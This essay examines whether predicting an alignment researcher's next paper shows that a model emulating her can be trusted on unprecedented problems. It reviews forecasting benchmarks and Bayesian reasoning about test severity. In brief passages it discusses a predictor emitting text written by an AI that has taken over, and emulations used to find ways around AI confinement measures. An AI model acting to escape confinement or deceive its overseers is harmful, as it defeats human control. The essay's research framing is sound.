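# Does predicting a researcher's next paper show that an emulation can be trusted on unprecedented alignment problems?

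## What is a next-paper test, and what is it supposed to show?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. This is hardest when the systems are more capable than the people who supervise them, because those people cannot simply check the systems' work.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe alignment progress as bottlenecked by human researchers, who don't have time to pursue many promising directions. This bottleneck matters more as AI models begin to help build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether the same models could speed up alignment work by as much. One proposal is to emulate the researchers. An emulation here is a model trained or prompted to produce the research that a particular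 person would produce. Elsewhere the word often has a much stronger meaning, a working copy of someone's brain.

### The proposal to imitate alignment researchers

The forum post *Project MIRI as a Service* (named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group) describes an ideal in which the minds of productive researchers are uploaded and run as thousands of fast copies. Since nobody can do that, the post proposes, as a substitute, collecting everything a person has written, training the best available language model further on those writings, and repeating this whenever a better model comes out. The uses it lists are fairly modest, such as finding ways around a set of confinement measures, criticising a research roadmap, or explaining how somebody's simple solution to alignment could go wrong.

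Arun Jose, in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, describes a strong and a weaker way to use a generative model for alignment research. In the strong version, a very capable model simulates a world containing a superhuman alignment researcher, and perhaps solves alignment outright. In the weaker version, a present-day model expands drafts, criticises proposals, or imitates a researcher to produce a batch of ideas, in the hope that a few are good. The strong version requires far more trust, because people can discard the bad ideas in a batch but have little way to check the answer to a problem that nobody can solve.

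John Wentworth's *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* gives both the simplest defence of the proposal and a long list of difficulties with it. Wentworth argues that imitated researchers should do at least as well as the real ones would have, and could do better because a model can run faster than real time. He adds that imitation is simple to train for, and that a good imitation is about as well aligned as the humans it copies. He makes one large assumption, that training produces an imitator and not a system with some other goal that happens to behave like one.

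His first objection is that predicting a person's outputs differs from simulating that person. Simulating researchers means running them as uploaded minds in a stable environment that the operators choose. People usually have in mind a language model that predicts text, which they might prompt for a post that Wentworth will publish in 2050. The operators of such a model do not choose the environment, and the model returns whatever text is likely given the world as it is. If that world is heading for an AI takeover before 2050, an accurate prediction is a text written by the victorious AI under Wentworth's name, presumably to help bring the takeover about. He does not think a prompt can remove this danger, because a prompt only selects among continuations that are likely in our world's text, and all of the training data comes from our world. Getting the model to predict text from a safer world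 would mean altering its internals, which researchers could do only in a basic form when he wrote.

This leads to Wentworth's dilemma. If he spends the next decades repeating himself, a model could predict his posts by interpolation, which means predicting a case among or close to the cases it learned from, but nobody would need those posts. The posts worth having contain ideas that no one has had yet, and to produce them the model must extrapolate, which means predicting a case outside that range. The user gets old material back if the model extrapolates too little, and the prediction includes the future AI as well if it extrapolates too much. Wentworth says that nobody knows how wide the window between the two is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful, and he recommends asking for the near future first.

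Wentworth also quantifies the limit. If a model assigns probability *p* to humanity surviving advanced AI on its present course, then survival takes log₂(1/*p*) bits of what he calls optimization pressure. A chance of 1 in 32 needs 5 bits, and a chance of about one in a million needs 20. In the 20-bit case, even a model whose internals had been set to "no AI takeover" would mostly return worlds in which something bizarre had prevented it, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid, and hardly any in which researchers were quietly at work. Wentworth concludes that imitation can provide only a limited number of bits, and he treats the number of bits as a direct measure of how far the model must go beyond its training data.

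A commenter under the post disputes equating improbability with distance from the training data. A particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is extremely unlikely, yet each day in it is ordinary, so a model can continue the sequence without difficulty. (If every day were a coin toss, twenty days would add up to 20 bits.) The objection seems right, since a researcher's next paper can be improbable in its details but ordinary in its approach. But it doesn't resolve the dilemma, which depends on distance from the training data. Another commenter suggests reducing that distance by repeatedly restarting the imitated researcher at the same date, with a written record of the work so far, and by checking with the real researcher from time to time.

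Despite his doubts, Wentworth calls imitation the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". If a model at or above human level were due next month and nobody could delay it, he would prompt it for alignment research dated in the near future at first, and read each output before asking for more.

### How the test works

Wentworth's example assumes that a model asked for a text from 2050 will try to forecast one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the models of the time instead produced what a person writing today might write under a later date. They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. One OpenAI model often classified newspaper excerpts as fake when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when dated 2100. Those models are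 long out of date, but the remedy that Hubinger and colleagues proposed is still of interest. They suggested training a model on text in date order, so that at every point it has been trained only on earlier text and must predict what comes next.

A next-paper test applies the same idea to one person. The testers give a model a researcher's work up to a cutoff date and score its predictions against what the researcher published later. Suppose a researcher named Paula Brandt works on detecting when a language model's answer conflicts with information in its internal states. She had published 30 papers by the end of 2024 and has published 12 since.

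The testers first set the cutoff at the end of 2024. The cutoff has to apply to the underlying language model as well as the material about Brandt, because general training text that runs into 2026 may include the 12 papers. The testers may therefore have to use an older, weaker model or choose a later cutoff, which leaves fewer papers to predict.

They then assemble the training material, which includes at least the 30 papers. If Brandt consents, it might also include drafts, abandoned projects, referee reports and correspondence, which show more of how she arrives at a paper than the finished papers do.

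The testers then ask the emulation for a prediction, and what they measure depends on how they ask. They can ask what Brandt will publish next, or they can state the problem that a later paper addresses and ask how Brandt would approach it. The first question also tests whether the emulation picks the problems she would pick. The second is closer to the intended use, in which somebody brings the emulation a problem and wants Brandt's approach to it, but stating the problem may give away much of the answer.

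Each of the 12 later papers is a target, a paper held back from the model for scoring. The testers might ask independent judges whether a prediction matches its target's question, method and main conclusion, or check whether it matches the real paper better than it matches similar ones. A commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service* suggests asking the emulation and the researcher the same questions, measuring how far their answers differ, and having the researcher rate the model as a substitute on several dimensions. Whichever comparison they use, the testers should score findings separately from methods. Whether one of Brandt's detectors works on a certain model is a fact about that model, so even a perfect copy of Brandt could guess wrong, as Brandt herself might have before running the experiment.

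The last step is to score the predictions, but the score means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is persistence, which assumes that the researcher will carry on with recent topics and methods. Suppose that the judges accept 9 of the emulation's 12 predictions (75 per cent) and 7 of the baseline's (58 per cent). Twelve papers is a small sample. Even if the papers were independent, which one person's papers are not, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the emulation's score would run from about 47 to 91 per cent, which includes the baseline's score.

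### Fidelity and competence

A next-paper test measures fidelity, which is how closely the emulation's response matches what the original researcher would have done, right or wrong. It does not measure competence, which is how good the response is as a solution. If Brandt spent 2025 on a detector that turned out to be useless, an emulation that proposed the same detector would score higher than one that proposed a better detector.

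Hubinger and colleagues found a small example of the difference when they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading of a paper that promised a full solution to the alignment problem. The model wrote that there is no single solution, then added generalities about defining goals and ethical considerations. This was quite a good guess at what a paper with that title would contain if somebody wrote it today, but it was worthless as alignment research. When they changed the heading to present the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote a text presented as the solution. They could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

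An AI can also do competent research without imitating a particular scientist. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that automated researchers built on Claude closed 85 per cent of a "deception safety gap", while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The automated researchers found fixes for all ten of the alignment failures they were given, and their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. The agents proposed methods, tested them and kept what raised the score.

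Even with results like these, fidelity matters for some kinds of task. Anthropic explains that each fix could be tested against an objective benchmark, unlike work on alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors through. Without a score, people who trust Brandt's judgement might accept an emulation's answer because it is the answer she would have given, but they need evidence of fidelity to do so. The case for emulation is therefore strongest on problems where nobody can check the output directly.

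### Three grades of "unprecedented"

Supporters hope to use emulations on unprecedented problems, a word that covers at least three situations.

A problem can be new to the researcher but not to the field. Brandt has never written about confining an AI system that tries to escape its test environment, but other people have, and their papers are probably in the language model's training data. An emulation can combine what it has learned about Brandt with what others have published.

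A problem can be new to the field. For example, a company might release a model with an unfamiliar design in which nobody has tried to detect deception, so there is no literature to borrow from. The difficulty is still familiar to Brandt, because her detectors have to find a signal in internal states and she has adapted them to new designs before.

A problem can also be new in kind, meaning that it differs from all past problems in what makes it hard, not only in its subject matter. The usual candidate is overseeing a system that understands its overseers' methods better than they do. A problem can be entirely new to the field without being new in kind, so counting the papers already published on a subject is not enough to determine which grade the problem belongs to.

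### From a passed test to trust

Set out as premises, the argument from a passed test to trust on unprecedented problems runs like this:

1. The emulation predicts Brandt's later papers.
2. So it has captured how Brandt thinks.
3. That way of thinking carries over to new problems.
4. So the emulation will be faithful to Brandt on those problems.

Testers can observe only the first of these. It fails if the model had already seen the targets, if the judges accepted vague predictions as matches, or if a persistence baseline would have done about as well.

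Concluding from the score that the emulation has captured how Brandt thinks is an inference to the best explanation. The inference fails if something else explains the score equally well. For example, her later papers might follow so closely from her earlier ones that anybody could guess them.

The third premise contains two claims. The first is that Brandt would approach a new problem the way she approached the old ones. That is false if the problem would make her drop her methods, learn a new field or bring in collaborators who change her mind. The second is that the model's copy of her habits would still match them on problems unlike those it learned from. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on, could make this second claim false. Even if two emulations agree on all 12 targets, they can disagree completely on a problem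 that resembles none of them.

The conclusion fails if either claim does, and it can hold for some grades of novelty but not others. An emulation might stay faithful to Brandt on problems that are new to her, do tolerably well on those new to the field, and fail completely to reproduce her thinking on a problem that is new in kind.

Even if the conclusion is true, it concerns only the emulation's fidelity to Brandt. To rely on the emulation's answer, its users must also assume that Brandt herself would handle the problem well. A commenter in an earlier forum discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, doubts this of people in general, because humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances and imitations of them would inherit the weakness. Wentworth defends imitation on the grounds that it does no worse than the researchers would have done. That defence allows for weaknesses the researchers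 would have had anyway, but not for a loss of fidelity, because an emulation that has drifted away from Brandt can do worse than she would.

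## Is a researcher's next paper a continuation of the earlier ones or a step beyond them?

Supporters of the next-paper test can say it tests extrapolation, because the emulation has never seen the papers it has to predict. Critics can answer that it tests only interpolation, because most papers continue earlier ones. Both can be right, because people use "extrapolation" and "interpolation" in at least three ways.

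### Three meanings of extrapolation

The narrowest meaning is geometric. A model can turn a paper or an image into a list of numbers, which is a point in space. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction for a point inside the hull of the training data, and extrapolation as prediction for a point outside it.

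Ruis (2021), in a blog post also titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, shows why few points fall inside. Suppose values run from 0 to 3 on each axis and four training points mark the corners of a 1-by-1 square. A random new point has a 1 in 9 chance of landing in the square. For a cube in three dimensions the chance is 1 in 27, and each further dimension divides it by three. In ten dimensions it is about 1 in 59,000, even though marking the corners now takes 1,024 training points.

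Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion. Real images showed a similar pattern. The researchers took the features that a trained network computes for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The hull of the training images contained 90 per cent of the test images with 10 features, 26 per cent with 20, and only 1 per cent with 30. Since such networks classify new images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that knowing whether a point lies inside the hull is little help in predicting how a model will do on it.

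In this sense, the answer is trivial for Paula Brandt, who had 30 papers before the cutoff. SPECTER2, a model made for scientific text, turns each paper into a point in 768 dimensions. The hull of 30 points spans at most 29 dimensions, so practically any later paper falls outside it, as would a lightly revised version of her thirtieth paper.

A point can also lie outside the hull and still be close to the data. If all the training points sit on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside their hull but may be very close to its neighbours. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that every test image fell outside the hull of the training images, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". A prediction is interpolation in this second sense if the training data densely cover the region around it, and this is the sense behind Wentworth's dilemma about asking a model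 for new ideas. Whether Brandt's next paper is close to her earlier ones depends on how the testers measure distance. A measure based on text mostly captures subject and vocabulary, so two papers on deception detectors could be close together even if the later one needed an idea that the earlier one did not.

The third meaning concerns whether the process that produced the cases has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that in high dimensions a model must go outside the hull even when the training and test cases come from the same distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. Image classifiers succeeded on test images that were new points from an old process, so their success is no evidence that a model will work when the process changes.

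*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that prediction under a changed distribution can be stable for some functions of very many variables, with an error that keeps shrinking at a known rate. But the method requires knowing in advance how the function depends on its different variables, and nobody knows that about a researcher's choices.

Confusingly, Kolmogorov and Wiener used "extrapolation" in the 1940s for predicting the future of a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In that sense every next-paper test involves extrapolation, because the paper being predicted comes later. But if extrapolation means predicting a process after it has changed, the same test involves only interpolation for as long as Brandt keeps working the way she did. Whether the process has changed matters most for unprecedented problems, because such a problem might change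 how she works.

### How far the past predicts the next paper

The simplest support for continuation comes from the persistence baseline. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) built several forecasting tasks from 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, using the first year to develop methods and the second to test them. One task is to rank a first author's likely co-authors. Ranking people by how often they had written with that author scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while standard methods that compared the content of people's papers scored at most 0.28. The top score, 0.49, came from a program that an AI agent had refined over 12 hours. That program is largely an elaborate form of persistence. It starts from past co-authors, adds those co-authors' own co-authors, and marks down anyone who has not published recently.

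Persistence did much worse at predicting which earlier papers a team would build on. Counting the team's past citations scored 0.10, and even the best method scored only 0.15. *PreScience* (2026), a summary of the same project by the research institute Ai2, adds that none of the baselines could reliably predict first-time collaborations.

Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, studied reading lists on a larger scale, with 1.04 million cases from many fields, about 140,000 of them set aside for testing. Each case pairs a researcher with the next paper they led. A retrieval system is given only what the researcher had published before a cutoff. It then ranks the papers in a pool of 2.33 million, excluding any published after the cutoff, by how likely the next paper is to cite them. A system could do well by returning the researcher's old references, so Pandey and colleagues mainly scored systems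 on works the researcher had not cited before.

In the main comparison, systems that used the researcher's record placed at least one newly cited work in their top 100 in 30 to 37 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for a ranking by popularity. Most of these systems look for works that resemble the researcher's earlier papers or have citation links to them, so their success shows how much of the new reading is close to the old. Predictions based on the researcher's own record were also much better than those based on the records of similar researchers.

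The systems were less successful at predicting works that the researcher had not cited before. When previously cited works also counted, the same systems succeeded in 34 to 46 per cent of cases. Part of that difference arises because excluding previously cited works leaves fewer works to find. After correcting for this, Pandey and colleagues still found success rates 2 to 8 percentage points lower for newly cited works, depending on the system. Success also required only one correct work. A system that found at least one new work in 32 per cent of cases recovered, on average, only 9 per cent of the new works. Even the combined top-100 lists of all 24 systems contained no correct works in more than a third of cases.

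A citation does not show that a work influenced the paper, so Pandey and colleagues also asked authors which works had shaped their papers. In 52 per cent of 1,633 cases, one system's top 100 included a work that the authors had named. The figure fell to 30 per cent of 904 cases when they counted only works that the researcher had not cited before. Neither these results nor the co-author rankings come from an emulation of one person, and predicting what influenced a paper is much less than predicting the paper itself. Still, both suggest that testers should expect a high score wherever a researcher repeats herself.

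Ajith and colleagues also simulated a year of AI research day by day, starting from the literature as it stood on 1 October 2024. For each simulated paper, their program picked a team and a set of references, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a title and abstract. Each day's papers then joined the literature that later ones could build on. Across six runs, the simulated papers were consistently less diverse than the real papers of the same period. They also became less novel during the year when the comparison included earlier simulated papers, but this decline largely disappeared when the comparison included only literature from before the simulation. The simulated papers had stayed about as far from the old literature but moved closer to one another.

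Real researchers explored a wider range of ideas than the simulation did, which is some evidence that human research is more than continuation. But the simulated teams and reference lists were more diverse than the real ones. The ideas narrowed when GPT-5 wrote the papers, so another model might have narrowed them less. Brandt's testers still have reason to be cautious, because 12 predictions could each look plausible yet resemble one another far more than her 12 real papers do.

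### Choices that earlier papers leave open

People who think that follow-on papers do test something harder can reply that a researcher who stays on the same topic still has many decisions to make. A reader of Brandt's thirtieth paper may be nearly certain that she will keep studying deception detectors, but won't know from it which models she will study next, whether she will accept more false alarms to catch more deception, or what she will do if her favourite method fails. Ai2 describes every paper as starting from a series of choices, including whom to work with, which earlier work to build on and what to contribute.

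*MUSES* gives a rough measure of how much information about the next paper is missing from a researcher's record. Adding the next paper's title to the record raised one system's success rate on newly cited works from 32 to 54 per cent, and adding the abstract raised it to 65 per cent. When Pandey and colleagues substituted the title of another researcher's paper from the same field and year, retrieval got slightly worse. The real title therefore carried information about the project that the record did not contain. Testers who state the problem that Brandt's next paper addresses give the emulation the same kind of information.

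An example from *PRESCIENCE* shows how much the remaining choices can depend on the early ones. In September 2025 a team published a way to detect when a language model lacks the information to answer a question, using a direction in the model's internal activations that indicates whether the question is answerable. Ajith and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent the team members' names, the paper's six key references and a search tool limited to older papers. The agent proposed a paper called "Answerability Directions" with the same central idea, and a judge model rated its similarity to the real one at 9 out of 10. But the agent proposed training simple classifiers on the activations, whereas the real team chose their direction by adding candidate directions to the activations and measuring how this affected the model's tendency to abstain. The agent could work out the central idea from the six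 references, but it had been given them and did not have to choose them itself.

Testers can score such choices separately. Before looking at any predictions, they might list five decisions for each of Brandt's 12 later papers and mark which of the 60 her earlier papers had already settled. If they did this afterwards, they might be tempted to count as open whatever the emulation got right. Suppose that 40 decisions were settled and 20 were open. A persistence baseline predicts all of the settled ones correctly and none of the open ones, so it scores 67 per cent. An emulation that gets 38 of the settled ones and 8 of the open ones right scores 77 per cent. Its lead is 10 percentage points overall, but 40 on the open decisions.

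Whether 8 out of 20 is impressive depends on how many someone unfamiliar with Brandt's work would have guessed correctly. Some of the open decisions may not have been hers. A co-author may have suggested the method, or the model she studied may have come out a month after the cutoff. An emulation could miss those decisions without misunderstanding Brandt.

### Other explanations of a pass

At least three things besides fidelity to Brandt's thinking could produce a good score, and each calls for its own control.

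The most obvious explanation for the emulation's score is persistence. The emulation may have learned only that Brandt's next paper tends to resemble her last few. The testers can check this by having the same judges assess the persistence baseline's predictions alongside the emulation's, without telling them which are which, and then comparing the two on the decisions where Brandt departed from her habits. If the emulation does no better there, persistence is enough to explain its score.

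Brandt's work may also have shifted along with her whole field. Ajith and colleagues found that such drift is partly predictable from simple trends. They fitted a straight line to the monthly number of papers on each of 202 AI topics and extended it through the following year. The predicted changes in each topic's share of papers correlated at 0.52 with the real changes. To find out whether an emulation has learned about Brandt or about her field, the testers can train a second one on a similar researcher's papers and score it against Brandt's targets.

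The last explanation is general ability. A strong model may arrive at Brandt's approach because it is sensible and many competent researchers would find it, particularly if the testers have stated the problem. Testers can control for this by giving the same underlying model the same question with no information about Brandt.

*PRESCIENCE* includes a comparison of this kind, and the personal information improved the predictions very little. GPT-5 wrote abstracts for future papers from their key references, and a judge model scored their similarity to the real abstracts from 1 to 10. A random key reference, submitted unchanged, scored 4.31. GPT-5 scored 5.64 with the references alone and 5.72 when it also saw some of the authors' earlier papers. Ajith and colleagues call this gain reliable, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the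 later GPT-5.2 did no better, scoring 5.60 with the references alone.

That comparison may underestimate what a model can learn from a person's record. GPT-5 saw at most three recent papers per author, and the key references had already revealed some of the authors' choices. An emulation trained on all of Brandt's papers and drafts might benefit considerably more. Its testers would still have to report how the underlying model scores without that material, to show how much the material contributes.

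### How far a pass should move a belief

Suppose the testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that their emulation is faithful to the way Brandt thinks, and an 80 per cent chance that it is a trajectory copier, which continues her recent line of work without capturing how she makes her choices. They set a pass mark for the 12 papers that a faithful emulation would reach 85 per cent of the time and a trajectory copier 70 per cent of the time.

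Out of 1,000 emulations in this position, 200 would be faithful, and 170 of those would pass. The other 800 would be copiers, and 560 of those would pass. That makes 730 passes, of which 170 come from faithful emulations:

P(faithful | pass) = (0.20 × 0.85) / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.23

A pass has raised the testers' belief that the emulation is faithful from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent. The increase is small because the likelihood ratio, the probability that a faithful emulation passes divided by the probability that a copier passes, is 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. A ratio of 1 would make a pass uninformative. A failure would change their belief more, lowering it to 11 per cent, because a copier is twice as likely to fail as a faithful emulation.

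Repeating the test would raise the belief above 50 per cent only after eight independent passes in a row. At 12 papers a round, that would take 96 papers, and Brandt has published 12 since the cutoff. The rounds would hardly be independent either, because a copier that does well on a researcher with steady habits will probably do well on her again.

Passing a test is much stronger evidence that an emulation is faithful if copiers rarely pass, even if faithful emulations often fail too. With surprising papers as targets, 40 per cent of faithful emulations might pass and only 10 per cent of copiers. One pass would then raise the testers' estimate of the probability that the emulation is faithful from 20 per cent to 50 per cent.

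These pass rates are invented. The testers can estimate the real rate for copiers by building some and testing them, but they cannot do the same for faithful emulations unless they already have one that they know to be faithful.

The easier test lacks what Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls severity. Roughly, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. A copier fails the harder test 90 per cent of the time but the easier one only 30 per cent, so passing the easier one is poor support for the claim that the emulation has captured how Brandt thinks. Judging severity this way doesn't require an initial estimate of how likely the emulation is to be faithful, which is useful when supporters and critics start from very different beliefs.

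Severity also depends on the claim being tested. A pass may be a severe test of the claim that the emulation has learned Brandt's usual topics, because a model that had not learned them would almost certainly fail, but it can still be a weak test of the claim that the emulation would choose as she does. Severity also depends on the rival explanation. If every persistence baseline fails, the testers have good reason to rule out persistence, but they still don't know whether a strong model that had no exposure to Brandt's work would have passed.

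## How well do models follow real researchers onto new topics?

A persistence baseline can do well while a researcher stays on one topic, but it should do much worse when she moves to another. Suppose Paula Brandt switched from deception detectors to confining AI systems. An emulation that had learned only her usual topics and methods might propose another detector, while one that had learned how she thinks might still predict her approach. Papers that researchers write after changing topic are therefore a harder test than most follow-on papers.

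### A benchmark of researchers who changed topic

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from 3,422 first-author papers by 217 AI researchers. Its main results cover 100 prominent researchers, whose papers ten senior PhD students annotated by hand. Software processed the papers of the other 117 and captured less detail.

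The annotators copied the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction. They grouped each researcher's papers by topic, with at least three papers per topic. Gu and colleagues then held back the topic with the latest average publication date and treated the earlier topics as the researcher's history. The average date of the held-back topic was most often about two years later than that of the history. Because the split relies on averages, a held-back paper can be older than some papers in the history, which a strict next-paper test would not allow.

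In the benchmark, the model receives the target paper's background, in the researcher's own words, and has to write the approach and the solution. It does not have to guess what the researcher will work on. In one example, the target paper investigates whether language models can teach weaker models. Its background ends with the statement that nobody yet knows how well language models can teach other agents to solve reasoning tasks through explanations, which is more or less the paper's research question. The benchmark therefore resembles the version of the next-paper test in which the testers state a problem and ask how Brandt would approach it.

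Gu and colleagues gave the model the background in all five conditions and varied what else it saw: nothing, two papers by a different researcher, two of the researcher's own papers on earlier topics, two of the researcher's other papers on the new topic, or the target's real motivation, including its core idea.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each answer's similarity to the real paper on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer earns 5 if its technical content is essentially identical, 4 if it has the same core idea but a modified implementation, and 3 if it identifies the problem but uses a clearly different method. Because the background reveals most of the problem, an answer can score 3 with little knowledge of the researcher.

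The judge also gave five scores, again from 1 to 5, for consistency with the researcher's way of thinking:

- premises: how the researcher usually frames a problem
- strategy: what the researcher favours in a trade-off, such as general theory over practical application
- logic: how the researcher argues from a problem to a solution
- keywords: the researcher's preferred terms
- taboos: whether the answer avoids approaches that the researcher has criticised

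GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored highest of the four models in the main comparison. Its results were:

| What GPT-5.1 saw besides the background | Similarity | Premises | Strategy | Logic | Keywords | Taboos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.64 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 3.81 | 4.40 |
| Another researcher's papers | 3.49 | 4.08 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.77 | 4.32 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.62 | 4.26 | 4.45 | 4.14 | 3.84 | 4.42 |
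| The researcher's other papers on the new topic | 3.72 | 4.51 | 4.63 | 4.34 | 3.99 | 4.52 |
| The target's real motivation | 3.99 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.48 | 4.08 | 4.61 |

### What the earlier papers added

In the main comparison, models scored 0.13 to 0.19 points higher on similarity with the researcher's own earlier papers than with a stranger's. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to who the researcher is.

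Gu and colleagues tested 19 models, and none had a higher similarity score with the researcher's earlier papers than with no papers at all. GPT-5.1 scored 3.62 with the papers and 3.64 without them, and the other three models in the main comparison also did slightly worse with them. GPT-3.5 came closest to improving, scoring 3.38 either way. The researcher's own papers led to better answers than a stranger's only because the stranger's papers lowered the scores more.

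The consistency scores are a little more favourable. Giving GPT-5.1 the researcher's earlier papers improved all five scores, by between 0.02 and 0.10 points. Showing it the target's real motivation improved them by between 0.21 and 0.48, so the gains from the earlier papers were between 6 and 21 per cent as large, depending on the score. Gu and colleagues report these scores without confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell whether a gain of 0.02 is more than chance.

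Papers on the new topic helped much more. Across the main models, consistency scores were 0.33 points higher on average with these papers than with papers on earlier topics. Gu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to find what a researcher's work in different areas has in common. This is plausible, but papers on the new topic also contain information that the earlier ones lack, such as methods the researcher learned after changing topics.

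### What human raters saw

Three senior PhD students also rated answers from two of the models, using one paper per researcher, which gave 100 answers in each condition. They classified each answer as unrelated to the researcher's thinking, a simple imitation of earlier work, a failed attempt to transfer the researcher's thinking, or a successful transfer.

When GPT-5.1 had only the papers on earlier topics, the raters classed 9 per cent of its answers as unrelated, 51 per cent as simple imitation, 38 per cent as failed attempts and 2 per cent as successes. For Qwen-3-235B, a large open model, the figures were 11, 58, 31 and 0 per cent. With papers on the new topic, GPT-5.1 still succeeded only 4 per cent of the time and Qwen-3-235B 1 per cent, but both gave far fewer answers that were unrelated or simple imitations. The combined share of such answers fell from 60 to 29 per cent for GPT-5.1.

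Two of the answers that Gu and colleagues reproduce show what the raters meant by imitation. For the target about teaching weaker models, a Qwen model was given two of the researcher's earlier papers, one on how language models handle conjunctions and one on grading short answers. It proposed to build on the conjunction dataset, reuse that paper's training procedure, and combine the two kinds of text features from the grading paper. The real researchers had the teaching model predict what its student would get wrong and explain only where an explanation was likely to help. The Qwen model's answer mentions tailoring explanations to gaps in the recipient's knowledge, but that idea was already in the background, and the answer gives no method for deciding when to explain.

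The other example is a 2014 paper on the sentiment of Twitter messages. The researcher's earlier papers had used the web as a source of free training data, and GPT-5.1 proposed a detailed system that did the same with social media. This was a reasonable extension of the earlier work, but the target paper describes a competition in which the organisers built a dataset and 46 teams submitted systems. The researcher had run the same competition the year before, but neither of the two papers that GPT-5.1 saw mentions it. GPT-5.1 did copy old methods here, but it could not have predicted the paper from insight into the researcher's thinking alone.

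### Training on the researcher's papers

Brandt's emulation would be trained on her papers, not just shown two of them. Gu and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, training a separate copy on each researcher's history. Training moved the similarity score from 3.22 to 3.21 for Llama and from 3.41 to 3.43 for Qwen, and moved no consistency score by more than 0.16. Each researcher had only about 19 papers, and some were held back as targets, so the copies had little to learn from. Drafts and correspondence might help, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

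Gu and colleagues also trained one model on everybody's papers together, with a written profile to tell it which researcher to imitate. Compared with showing the same models the history, this raised scores on a standard measure of words shared with the real paper, from 24.1 to 28.0 for Llama and from 22.1 to 27.2 for Qwen. But nine of the ten consistency scores fell, including Qwen's score for premises, which dropped from 3.51 to 2.71. Only Llama's score for taboos improved. Gu and colleagues think that training on many people at once averages out what is distinctive about each. Testers who scored emulations by word overlap would have preferred the jointly trained model, even though the judge rated it less like the researcher on almost every consistency score.

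Careful prompting did better than either kind of training. In the most elaborate version, the model drafts an answer, searches the researcher's papers for material to improve it, and rewrites it in the researcher's manner. Qwen's similarity score rose from 3.33 to 3.64 and its score for premises from 3.51 to 4.01. However, the rewriting step gives the model a description of the researcher's premises, strategy, logic, keywords and taboos. These are the five things the judge scores, so some of the gain may come from writing to fit the judge's criteria.

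### Problems with the measurements

The benchmark uses introductions as a record of how a researcher thinks. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion with peers, revision and field conventions all shape an introduction. Researchers also tend to write the introduction after they know how the project turned out, so it may present a neat line of reasoning that nobody followed at the time.

The five consistency scores have a further problem. Before the judge scores the answers, a language model writes a profile of the researcher from the target and the earlier papers. It is told to work out how the thinking in the target is inherited from the earlier papers and to pick five papers that best prove this. It will probably find some inheritance even if the researcher has changed her approach completely. The judge also sees the real answer while it scores the tested model's. An answer that resembles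 the target for any reason, including the model's general ability, is therefore likely to look consistent with the researcher.

This may be why GPT-5.1 scored above 4 on four of the five measures without being given any of the researcher's earlier papers. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that any researcher in the field could have written gets a 3, and one that captures the researcher's core ways of thinking gets a 4. Part of the reason for the high scores may be that the background is in the researcher's words and shows how she frames the problem. GPT-5.1 may also have seen some of the papers in training. The 2014 paper on Twitter had been public for more than a decade, and the benchmark does not limit its targets to papers published after a model was trained.

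Prior exposure would raise the scores in every condition, including the one with no history, leaving less room for a researcher's papers to help. This could hide a real benefit. But prior exposure probably doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement, because weaker models with plenty of room to improve gained nothing in similarity either.

The human ratings don't depend on the small judge model, but they are uncertain too. The raters' agreement was 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level of agreement, a difference between 0 and 2 successes in 100 is too small to rank the two models. Gu and colleagues report ratings only for answers that models wrote, not for the real papers, so it is unclear how often even the researcher's own work would count as a successful transfer of her thinking.

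All the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the results don't show the limit of what models can do.

### Predicting the hidden experiments in safety papers

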